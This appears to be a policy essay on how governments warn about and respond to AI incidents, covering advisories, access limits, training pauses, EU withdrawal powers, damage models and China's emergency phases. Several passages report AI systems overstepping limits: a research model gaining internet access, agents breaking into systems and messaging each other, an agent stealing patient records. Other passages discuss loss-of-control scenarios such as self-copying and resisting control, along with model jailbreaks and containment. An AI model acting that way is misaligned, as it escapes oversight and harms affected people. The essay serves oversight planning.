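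Participation is voluntary, so Gold Eagle cannot make anyone install a repair. It may also have trouble getting information. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that when it started, the legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information with the government were due to expire on 30 September. A company's lawyers will hesitate to send details of an unrepaired flaw if they don't know whether the protections will last. Congress could fix this by making the protections permanent. Paying maintainers to write repairs would probably do more good than adding another reporting channel.

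### Public advisories

A government cannot contact everyone who runs a vulnerable system, so at some point it has to issue a public warning. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, not years. They told leaders to replace old systems, fix faulty software and limit who can access critical systems.

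The Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies had jointly warned about Chinese hackers in American infrastructure in May 2023, but a joint warning about a whole technology was unusual. A former intelligence official writing in The Cipher Brief could not recall any other joint public warning by the five, which overlooks the 2023 one. Outside experts mentioned in the same article did not think the models posed a wholly new threat.

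The warning has held up well so far. The PHP flaws came to light within two months, and Britain's surge in reported AI-assisted attacks came in November. But the warning set no deadline and was addressed to everybody, so no one in particular was at fault if nobody acted on it. An expert quoted in Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* said the businesses most at risk were small ones that had spent little on security. These businesses are also the least likely to read a statement by spy agencies.

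The December cryptography warning was harder to write because OpenAI and Anthropic had to conceal the problem. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They write in a joint statement, published by OpenAI, that they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other weaknesses openly because neither affected a system in use.

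On 2 December the NSA announced a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information and urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. A joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security researcher who explains that the NSA was thinking of adversaries who collect encrypted data now to read later.

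The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple test for this danger. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until someone can break the old cryptography.

Britain wants its highest-priority services to switch to new cryptography by 2031, about four years away. Medical records that are encrypted just before the switch and must stay secret for 20 years are safe only if the old cryptography lasts 24 years. For a shop's stock list that matters for a month, it needs to last little more than four years. The joint statement from ONCD, NSA and CISA gave no timetable or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies could have avoided most of the confusion by saying which kinds of data should move first.

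Britain's message was clearer. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a discovery about algorithms in current use was "valid", kept its target dates, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. It also said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Protecting the rest will be slow. The centre's technology chief, quoted in LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, compared the work to preparing for the year 2000, when engineers had to check software almost everywhere.

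### When the warning itself does harm

A public warning can show attackers where to look. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises against vague teasers for this reason, though it accepts announcements that a security release is coming. How much a warning reveals depends on the remedy. People needed a file that revealed the flaw to install the PHP fix. The remedy for the cryptographic weaknesses is to adopt standards that have been public since 2024, so the agencies could recommend it and still keep the discovery secret. An official drafting an advisory should first look for advice that doesn't reveal the flaw, such as disconnecting a type of equipment, and hold back the details until a repair is ready.

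Secrecy also means that people without the details have to take the warning on trust. In Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*, Cloudflare's chief executive could confirm only that the company had been briefed on something and that it was a big deal. A government can ask a few respected outsiders to examine the confidential evidence and publicly vouch for it.

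Panic, which officials also worry about, is rare even in serious danger, according to a review of five decades of disaster research, *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (Clarke, 2002). A more realistic problem is a shortage caused by many people each doing something sensible. In March 2012 a British minister suggested that drivers keep a can of petrol at home in case tanker drivers went on strike. Within two days petrol sales were 172% above normal, according to the retailers' association, and filling stations ran dry, although the strike never took place.

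A warning that attackers are about to hit a named bank could start a run in the same way. Governments should tell the central bank first, so that it can have cash ready before any announcement. Markets may also react to a vague warning. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply although nobody had said that the new findings affected it.

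Advice to disconnect also does damage. Britain's cyber centre told organisations that could not install the PHP fix to take their systems offline, and 32 government services went down, largely as a precaution. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* notes that Australia's cyber agency took down its own website, which carried its advice on the flaws. An agency should keep a plain copy of its guidance on a server that runs different software. Some experts have since called the threat overblown, but they had three weeks' evidence that the attack was difficult to carry out, and the agencies did not have that evidence when they acted.

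### Preparing people for fabricated material

A fake video has no flaw to repair, so officials have to influence how people respond to it. They can teach people about manipulation in advance, warn them about a particular fake, or correct it once it spreads.

Teaching people in advance to recognise manipulation has a small effect but is cheap. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language meant to stir up anger. Within a day, viewers were about five percentage points more likely than other users to recognise a technique in a test question. The videos cost as little as five cents a view, so each extra person who recognised a technique cost about a dollar.

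The effect also fades. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) found that a game about fake news still helped players three months later if researchers tested them regularly. Without the tests, most of the benefit disappeared within two months. Later experiments by Maertens and colleagues, with more than 11,000 participants, found that texts and videos could remain effective for about a month, and that reminders prolonged the effect. A government preparing for an election should therefore run its campaign in the month before the vote and repeat it.

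For a specific false claim, a correction afterwards may work better than a warning beforehand. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which researchers told people whether headlines were true or false before, while or after they read them. A week later, people told afterwards made 25.3% fewer mistakes than people told nothing, compared with 8.6% fewer for those told during reading and 5.7% fewer for those told before. However, a week is too long to wait if a crowd is already walking to the counting hall. No experiment has measured whether any of these methods prevents a riot.

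General warnings about deepfakes can backfire. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings about AI-generated videos did not help people spot them and made people more likely to think that real videos were fake. This could help politicians dismiss genuine recordings. Teaching people about manipulation techniques may not have this problem. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments by Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that such teaching helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general.

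Officials would therefore do better to tell people where to find genuine footage than to tell them to beware of fakes. For the counting hall, that means publicising the live camera in the weeks before the vote. Officials can also expose a specific fake they know is coming. On 3 February 2022 the US government announced that Russia was planning to stage and film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. Russia invaded three weeks later, but the announcement made such a film harder to use. Officials declined to give reporters evidence when asked, so the warning depended on how much people trusted the government.

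### Limits on who may use a model

If a model itself is dangerous, a government can try to keep it from the people most likely to misuse it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Horizon explains that the Commerce Department used export controls, which it had until then mostly applied to AI hardware.

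Mythos was known to be very good at finding security flaws, but the immediate cause of the order was probably a problem with Fable, the public model. According to Regan, Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The order was in force when the Five Eyes issued their warning on 22 June. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported on 14 July that the government had lifted it. The order must have lasted less than six weeks, since the policy debate about export controls began only after the executive order of 2 June.

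Dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives signed an open letter asking for "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. They argued that defenders must find and fix flaws faster than their adversaries, which is harder without the best tools. The Five Eyes statement illustrates their point, because it urged organisations to use AI in their defences while the United States was barring citizens of the other four countries from two of the strongest models.

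Restricting access by nationality was also a poor match for the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign spy can use an American's account. The order's advantage was speed, because officials could use existing export controls instead of waiting for a new law. Cutting off access also gave time to repair the safeguards. A better order would have restricted the dangerous ability for users of every nationality, with exceptions for hospitals, utilities and security teams whose identity the company had checked.

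OpenAI has done something like this voluntarily. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. It would release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This lets most customers keep working, but it relies on safeguards to stop them from using the restricted abilities. If someone finds a jailbreak, the company may have to withdraw the model from everyone until it has a fix.

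### Delayed releases and paused training

Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to prepare before a new ability becomes widely available. Some developers have held back models so that selected partners could repair flaws first. The delay is useful only if the partners know what to repair and have the staff to do it. It also becomes less useful once a rival releases a similar model, so a government that wants a month's delay from one company should ask the others too.

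A pause in training addresses a different danger, that the developer's own system escapes its limits. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

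The 11-day pause was long enough to change how OpenAI worked, and it shows that a leading developer can stop without lasting damage to its business. It would have been more valuable in late May, before OpenAI's agents broke into anyone's systems. But OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to restart. A government would want to know in advance which events trigger a pause, and would want someone outside the company to confirm that the cause has been fixed before work resumes.

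American officials can ask for a pause, as when the White House asked OpenAI to limit a release in the summer, but no federal law written for frontier models lets them order one. To compel a company to pause, they would have to use powers designed for something else, such as export controls. Gold describes widespread calls from the AI industry for more consistent rules. A narrow power to order a short pause, with published conditions and a quick appeal to a court, would be more predictable for companies than the current arrangement.

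Pausing the training of new models does nothing about models that are already in use. If criminals are attacking hospitals with a model released in March, pausing the training of its successor will not stop those attacks.

### Withdrawal from the EU market

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can proceed in stages:

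1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make that offer binding.
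4. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls this last step a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

These stages suit a strategic warning. If tests show that a model can take over hospital networks, the Commission can obtain the developer's evidence, check it and agree on limits over several weeks. The same stages are too slow for an attack in progress. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. The Commission can shorten this period in urgent cases, but it still needs enough evidence to defend the decision in court. In the first hours of an attack, it will depend on the developer agreeing to act.

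Withdrawal also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A clinic may use the model to translate for patients, and a security team may use it to find the attackers who prompted the withdrawal. The Commission can reduce the damage by first restricting only one of the model's abilities, or by giving essential services a few weeks to move to another model. It should ask large users now which of their services would stop without the model, because it will not have time to find out during an incident.

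The power also applies only within the EU, so a criminal elsewhere can keep using a withdrawn model to attack a target inside it. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot remove the copies that people have already downloaded. For those models, the Commission has to act before release, when the only evidence may be the developer's own tests.

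## Prevention compared with response

A government with $10 million a year for AI incidents can spend it on earlier warning, through monitoring, model testing and a staffed intake desk, or on a faster and stronger response, through engineers on call, backups and spare equipment. Which does more good depends mainly on how quickly the damage grows.

### A simple model of damage

Suppose damage doubles every T hours until someone stops the incident. Stopping it h hours sooner then divides the total damage by

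2^(h ÷ T).

Acting 24 hours sooner avoids four doublings if damage doubles every 6 hours, cutting the total to one-sixteenth, but only two doublings if it doubles every 12 hours, cutting the total to a quarter.

Some damage comes all at once, and some builds up steadily. The figures here are invented.

| Incident | How the damage builds up | Total if stopped after 48 hours | Total if stopped after 24 hours |
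|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent spreads from one town council's network to the next | $10,000 at first, doubling every 6 hours | $2.56 million | $160,000 |
| An AI agent steals a hospital's patient records and publishes them | $10 million at once | $10 million | $10 million |
| A chatbot gives people wrong advice about a state benefit | $5,000 a day | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Stopping the spreading agent a day sooner saves $2.4 million, whether through earlier detection or faster repair, so the government should pay for whichever saves time at the lower cost. Responding to the theft of the hospital records saves little because nobody can make the records secret again, and only a warning before the theft would help. An ordinary response is good enough for the chatbot, since a day's delay costs $5,000.

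The Medicare breach was sudden in this sense, because the agent obtained the data within about an hour. The Hugging Face attack was more like the spreading agent, and the wrong answers about voting were more like the benefit advice.

Reliability matters as well as speed. Suppose the $10 million buys either monitoring that gives 24 hours' earlier warning in half of all incidents, or a response team that acts 12 hours sooner in every incident. Both save 12 hours on average, but for the spreading agent, monitoring lowers the average damage to $1.36 million, while the response team lowers it to $640,000. With monitoring, most of the remaining damage comes from the half of incidents where it gives no earlier warning. A government that could afford both would lower the average to $340,000.

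The opposite is true of the hospital records. If the monitoring prevents half of such thefts, it saves $5 million on average, while the response team saves nothing. With these figures, the response team is the better purchase only if spreading incidents are at least about seven times as common as sudden ones.

The model has serious limits. Its result is very sensitive to how fast the damage from an AI incident grows, and there are no good measurements of this. If damage doubled every 3 hours instead of every 6, acting a day earlier would cut it 256-fold. Growth also stops when the targets run out. If an agent can get into 1,000 networks and doubles its reach every 6 hours, it will reach them all in about 60 hours, so acting on the fifth day instead of the sixth prevents no damage.

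An incident can also spread too fast for anyone to respond. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by a computer worm called Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and installing it would have protected those machines, whereas a response team could not have acted in time.

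Slow damage can also become sudden. For example, a wrong answer about voter registration does little harm until the deadline passes, when it is too late to correct. Finally, the model leaves out the harm from false alarms, so it somewhat overstates the net benefit of warning.

### The case for response

A warning system can only watch for incidents that somebody has imagined. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is unusually hard to predict, because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude, abilities can appear abruptly and systems fail in unexpected ways. They criticise governments for ranking threats by likelihood and then preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread,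 and they worked badly against COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out new risks more than two years away, or with an estimated likelihood below once in 100,000 years.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reaches a similar conclusion from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. If Perrow was right, some incidents will get past any warning system, and governments will need to be able to respond to them.

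Hugging Face had no warning in July, but its defences detected the intruder and its staff ended the attack within two days. It also needed an AI model to help analyse the attack, and according to NDTV's *Explained*, it used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A response team should find out before an incident which models it can use, since a model's safeguards may not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

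### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments work out what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than ask which crisis is most likely. For example, officials can imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, they can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. Defence and disaster planners already use this approach, known as capability-based planning. The proposed version for AI has four steps.

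1. Collect scenarios. The researchers chose four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They varied three features in each class. For cyberattacks, these were whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three two-way features give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a severe scenario to fit each.
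2. List capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. The list has 65.
3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The raters then score, from 1 to 3, how much it would help and how much harm it would do.
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring. Another counts only those that change the outcome of the crisis, and a third only those that nothing else could replace in the very worst cases.

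The scenarios are meant to be varied rather than likely, because a narrow set distorts the result. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed towards terrorism.

The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so it treats its findings as illustrations:

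- Getting the right institutions to work on the crisis, and acting jointly with other countries, came top under nearly every rule.
- The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, whereas cutting off a model in use was decisive in 32%.
- Governments could not improvise most of these capabilities in time. The shortfall was largest for loss of control, at 62% of the combinations rated, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36%.
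- Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

The last finding is the most troubling for anyone with a small budget. If a response needs 12 capabilities and a government has 11, its spending on those 11 may achieve very little. But the finding is tentative, because only a few people judged what counted as a substitute, and no government has ever had to deal with such an event.

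The first finding is more immediately useful. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allies would work in one. Both seem worth doing even if one doubts the ratings.

The study supports broad preparation, but it does not show that response deserves more money than warning. Detection and monitoring are among the capabilities its method covers. The rating rules also make a direct comparison unfair, because raters assumed for each capability that those that should come before it were missing and those that should follow it were in place. They would therefore rate detection as if a good response were ready, and containment as if detection had failed. A finance ministry that used the scores to divide a budget between detection and containment would favour detection partly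 because of this assumption.

The method also leaves out triggers. A government can use it to conclude that it should be able to cut off a model, but not to decide when to do so. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Why a response still needs a warning

Some measures work only if they are taken before an incident, and extra money for response cannot change this. A software fix installed after an attacker has taken the data can only protect against later attackers, and a vaccine takes weeks to produce immunity.

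To respond quickly, governments also need agreed thresholds for acting and independent information about the incident. In the RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, senior officials with the powers of a cabinet had to handle criminals' mass misuse of an AI model that their own government had backed. Shamir and colleagues report that without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also lost time because they depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

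An early warning is of little use if nobody can act on it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025. It cautions that reporting rules without enforcement may only lead to incidents being documented faster, and that for the most serious incidents, even rapid detection followed by a response may be inadequate. This is a good reason to prevent such incidents during development, but governments will still want to know when prevention has failed.

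RAND's 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies, which covers detection, escalation and containment, shows how closely warning and response depend on each other. RAND found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. RAND also warns that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The study therefore recommends spending on both detection and response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detection and track computing resources, and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and rehearse their escalation procedures.

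*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts with response instead. Its framework covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and deliberately leaves out detection. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even when detection works badly, because some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

The framework distinguishes accidents from incidents in which an AI system actively resists control. In an accident, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers should disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Governments and companies could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. If an AI system actively resists control, officials should escalate step by step, and each more damaging step should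 need approval from a higher level. A drastic measure is justified only when the incident threatens at least roughly as much damage as the measure would cause.

This is a sensible design, but it depends on detection, which it does not cover. A circuit breaker needs a sensor, so it is a small warning system in which a machine makes the decision. Officials also have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before choosing between the two approaches, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how they would tell. The most extreme measures require very high confidence that the threat is real, which Gruetzemacher also acknowledges may be hard to obtain quickly. A government could use the framework to decide what to prepare, but it would still have to fund the work of gathering evidence to justify using it.

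### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law makes warning a separate phase. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe how the law divides emergency work in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The right-hand column lists some of their suggestions for AI.

| Phase | Purpose | Suggested use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and prepare for them | Developers commit in advance to safeguards for each level of dangerous capability |
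| Monitoring and early warning | Detect an emergency as early as possible | Regular capability tests; monitoring for suspicious requests and for models that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency and limit harm | Restrict access to the model and report to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that do not assign blame; exercises based on past incidents |

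The authorities already use these phases for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Officials who run the second phase, detection, can fail at it even if the response in the third phase succeeds, which makes it harder for a ministry to spend its whole budget on rescue equipment. The first two phases also separate preparing for an emergency from detecting one, which many Western proposals treat as a single task.

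President Xi Jinping called for AI monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response in April 2025. That September, the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. According to Lexis China, it adapts the four phases for companies, ending with "review and improvement".

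The national plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats Xi's three tasks, but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the only specific risks the plan lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has proposed an emergency mechanism covering several ministries, with regular drills, which suggests that the present arrangements are incomplete.

China has moved further on AI agents. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, a May 2026 policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China is also preparing a mandatory national safety standard for agents. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, so the authorities would probably still depend on a developer to notice something like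 the messages between OpenAI's agents in May.

The best test so far involved OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent that spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent might take unauthorised actions. In March the national computer emergency team added that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. Regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

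In this case, officials gave a warning and acted on it, apparently before any major harm, but they were mostly giving orders to their own offices. Stopping a profitable private developer in the middle of a training run would be much harder.

Much of the system is also still voluntary or aimed at other problems. Zhang and colleagues observe that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures. They cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. They therefore propose requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to write down in advance what they will do at each threshold, which would tie warnings to specific measures.

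### Returns on early warning in other fields

Weather services have the best evidence that early warnings save more than they cost. In *Adapt Now* (2019), the Global Commission on Adaptation, a group of political and business leaders, estimated that 24 hours' notice of a storm or heatwave can cut the damage by 30%. It also estimated that spending $800 million on warning systems in developing countries would avoid losses of $3 billion to $16 billion a year.

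A 30% cut is far less than the sixteenfold cut in the model, because people cannot stop a storm and can only move themselves and some of their property out of its way. An official with the means to stop an AI agent may be able to stop it completely, so a day's warning of an AI incident could be worth more than a day's warning of a storm.

Bangladesh shows how much those means matter. A cyclone in November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. By one estimate, about 90% of people in the area knew it was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in a strong building. The country later trained volunteers to spread warnings and built thousands of shelters. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar or greater strength, killed about 3,400 people in 2007 by the official count. Neither the warnings alone nor the shelters alone account for the lower death toll.

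The World Bank economist Stéphane Hallegatte estimated in 2012 that better weather services and warnings in developing countries would return between 4 and 36 dollars for every dollar spent. At least three-quarters of the estimated benefit came from ordinary uses, such as helping farmers and power companies plan, rather than from averted disasters. The estimated cost was low because other countries had already paid for the satellites and global forecasts.

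Both points carry over to AI to some extent. Tests that reveal a dangerous hacking ability also help companies to fix software in normal times, and developers already keep the logs that a warning system would need. But the ratio does not carry over. Meteorologists check their forecasts every day and have decades of storms to learn from, and an attacker, unlike a storm, might change plans in response to a forecast.

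Epidemics are closer to the model because infections do grow by doubling. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Infections were doubling roughly every three to four days at the time, so the simple model would have predicted a cut of about 75%. The inquiry's figure is probably lower partly because many people had begun to avoid one another before the lockdown.

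The inquiry's figure measures the value of acting earlier, but it does not show that more monitoring would have led to earlier action. Ministers had known about the virus for more than two months by then. Better testing would have shown them sooner how far it had spread, but much of the week was lost to slow decision-making. A government that uses such figures to justify more monitoring may spend money on detection when it needs to make decisions faster.

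Early warning of AI incidents is therefore probably worth paying for, particularly where someone can stop the harm quickly. But an official who promises the finance ministry a tenfold return would be relying on a figure from a field with far better data. It would be more honest to run unannounced tests for a year, measure how many hours each purchase saves, and then use the model with a range of doubling times.

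### Large and small states

A country can use another's warning at almost no cost, but it needs its own capacity to respond. The British institute can send a finding to 50 governments in an afternoon, but Britain cannot send engineers to all of them that night. Small states should therefore rely on others for much of their warning and spend most of their own money on response.

Testing also costs a small country more per person. The British institute's budget of about $88 million is roughly $1.30 for each person in Britain. An institute of the same size would cost Estonia more than $60 a person, and developers would have less reason to show it their unreleased models. Estonia could instead pay for a few specialists who understand other countries' findings and know which Estonian systems are exposed.

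The value of spending on warning depends more on where the developers are based than on population. An extra dollar probably achieves most in the United States and China, which can compel the companies that see most of the first signs. That spending also protects other countries that receive the warning. The United States has been slow to use this advantage, given how little it spends on its own institute. A populous country with few leading developers, such as Indonesia, is in some ways closer to Estonia's position, although it can afford more specialists.

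Large states also need a strong response, because they have more targets and because much of the computing equipment is on their territory. Mengesha and colleagues point out that computing power is easier to cut off where the computers are. For a small state whose attacker is using a data centre abroad, the most useful response capability may be an agreement that lets its officials ask the host country to disconnect a machine at night. Gruetzemacher argues that no single country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed AI systems without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

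A small state can still gain by responding well. Jackson argues that countries which adopt advanced AI later but handle its accidents better could end up ahead of those that developed it first, because they could keep more of the benefit after subtracting the damage. The argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, but it gives a finance minister a reason to pay for backups and paper procedures without having to predict a catastrophe.

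A country that relies on others for warnings risks not receiving them. Australia had an AI institute and close allies, but still waited 83 days for OpenAI's email. A small state should seek agreements with at least two foreign institutes and ask developers to notify it directly as a condition of selling to its government. It also needs to pay for its own duty desk, because an ally's warning is of little use if it arrives overnight and nobody reads it for days.
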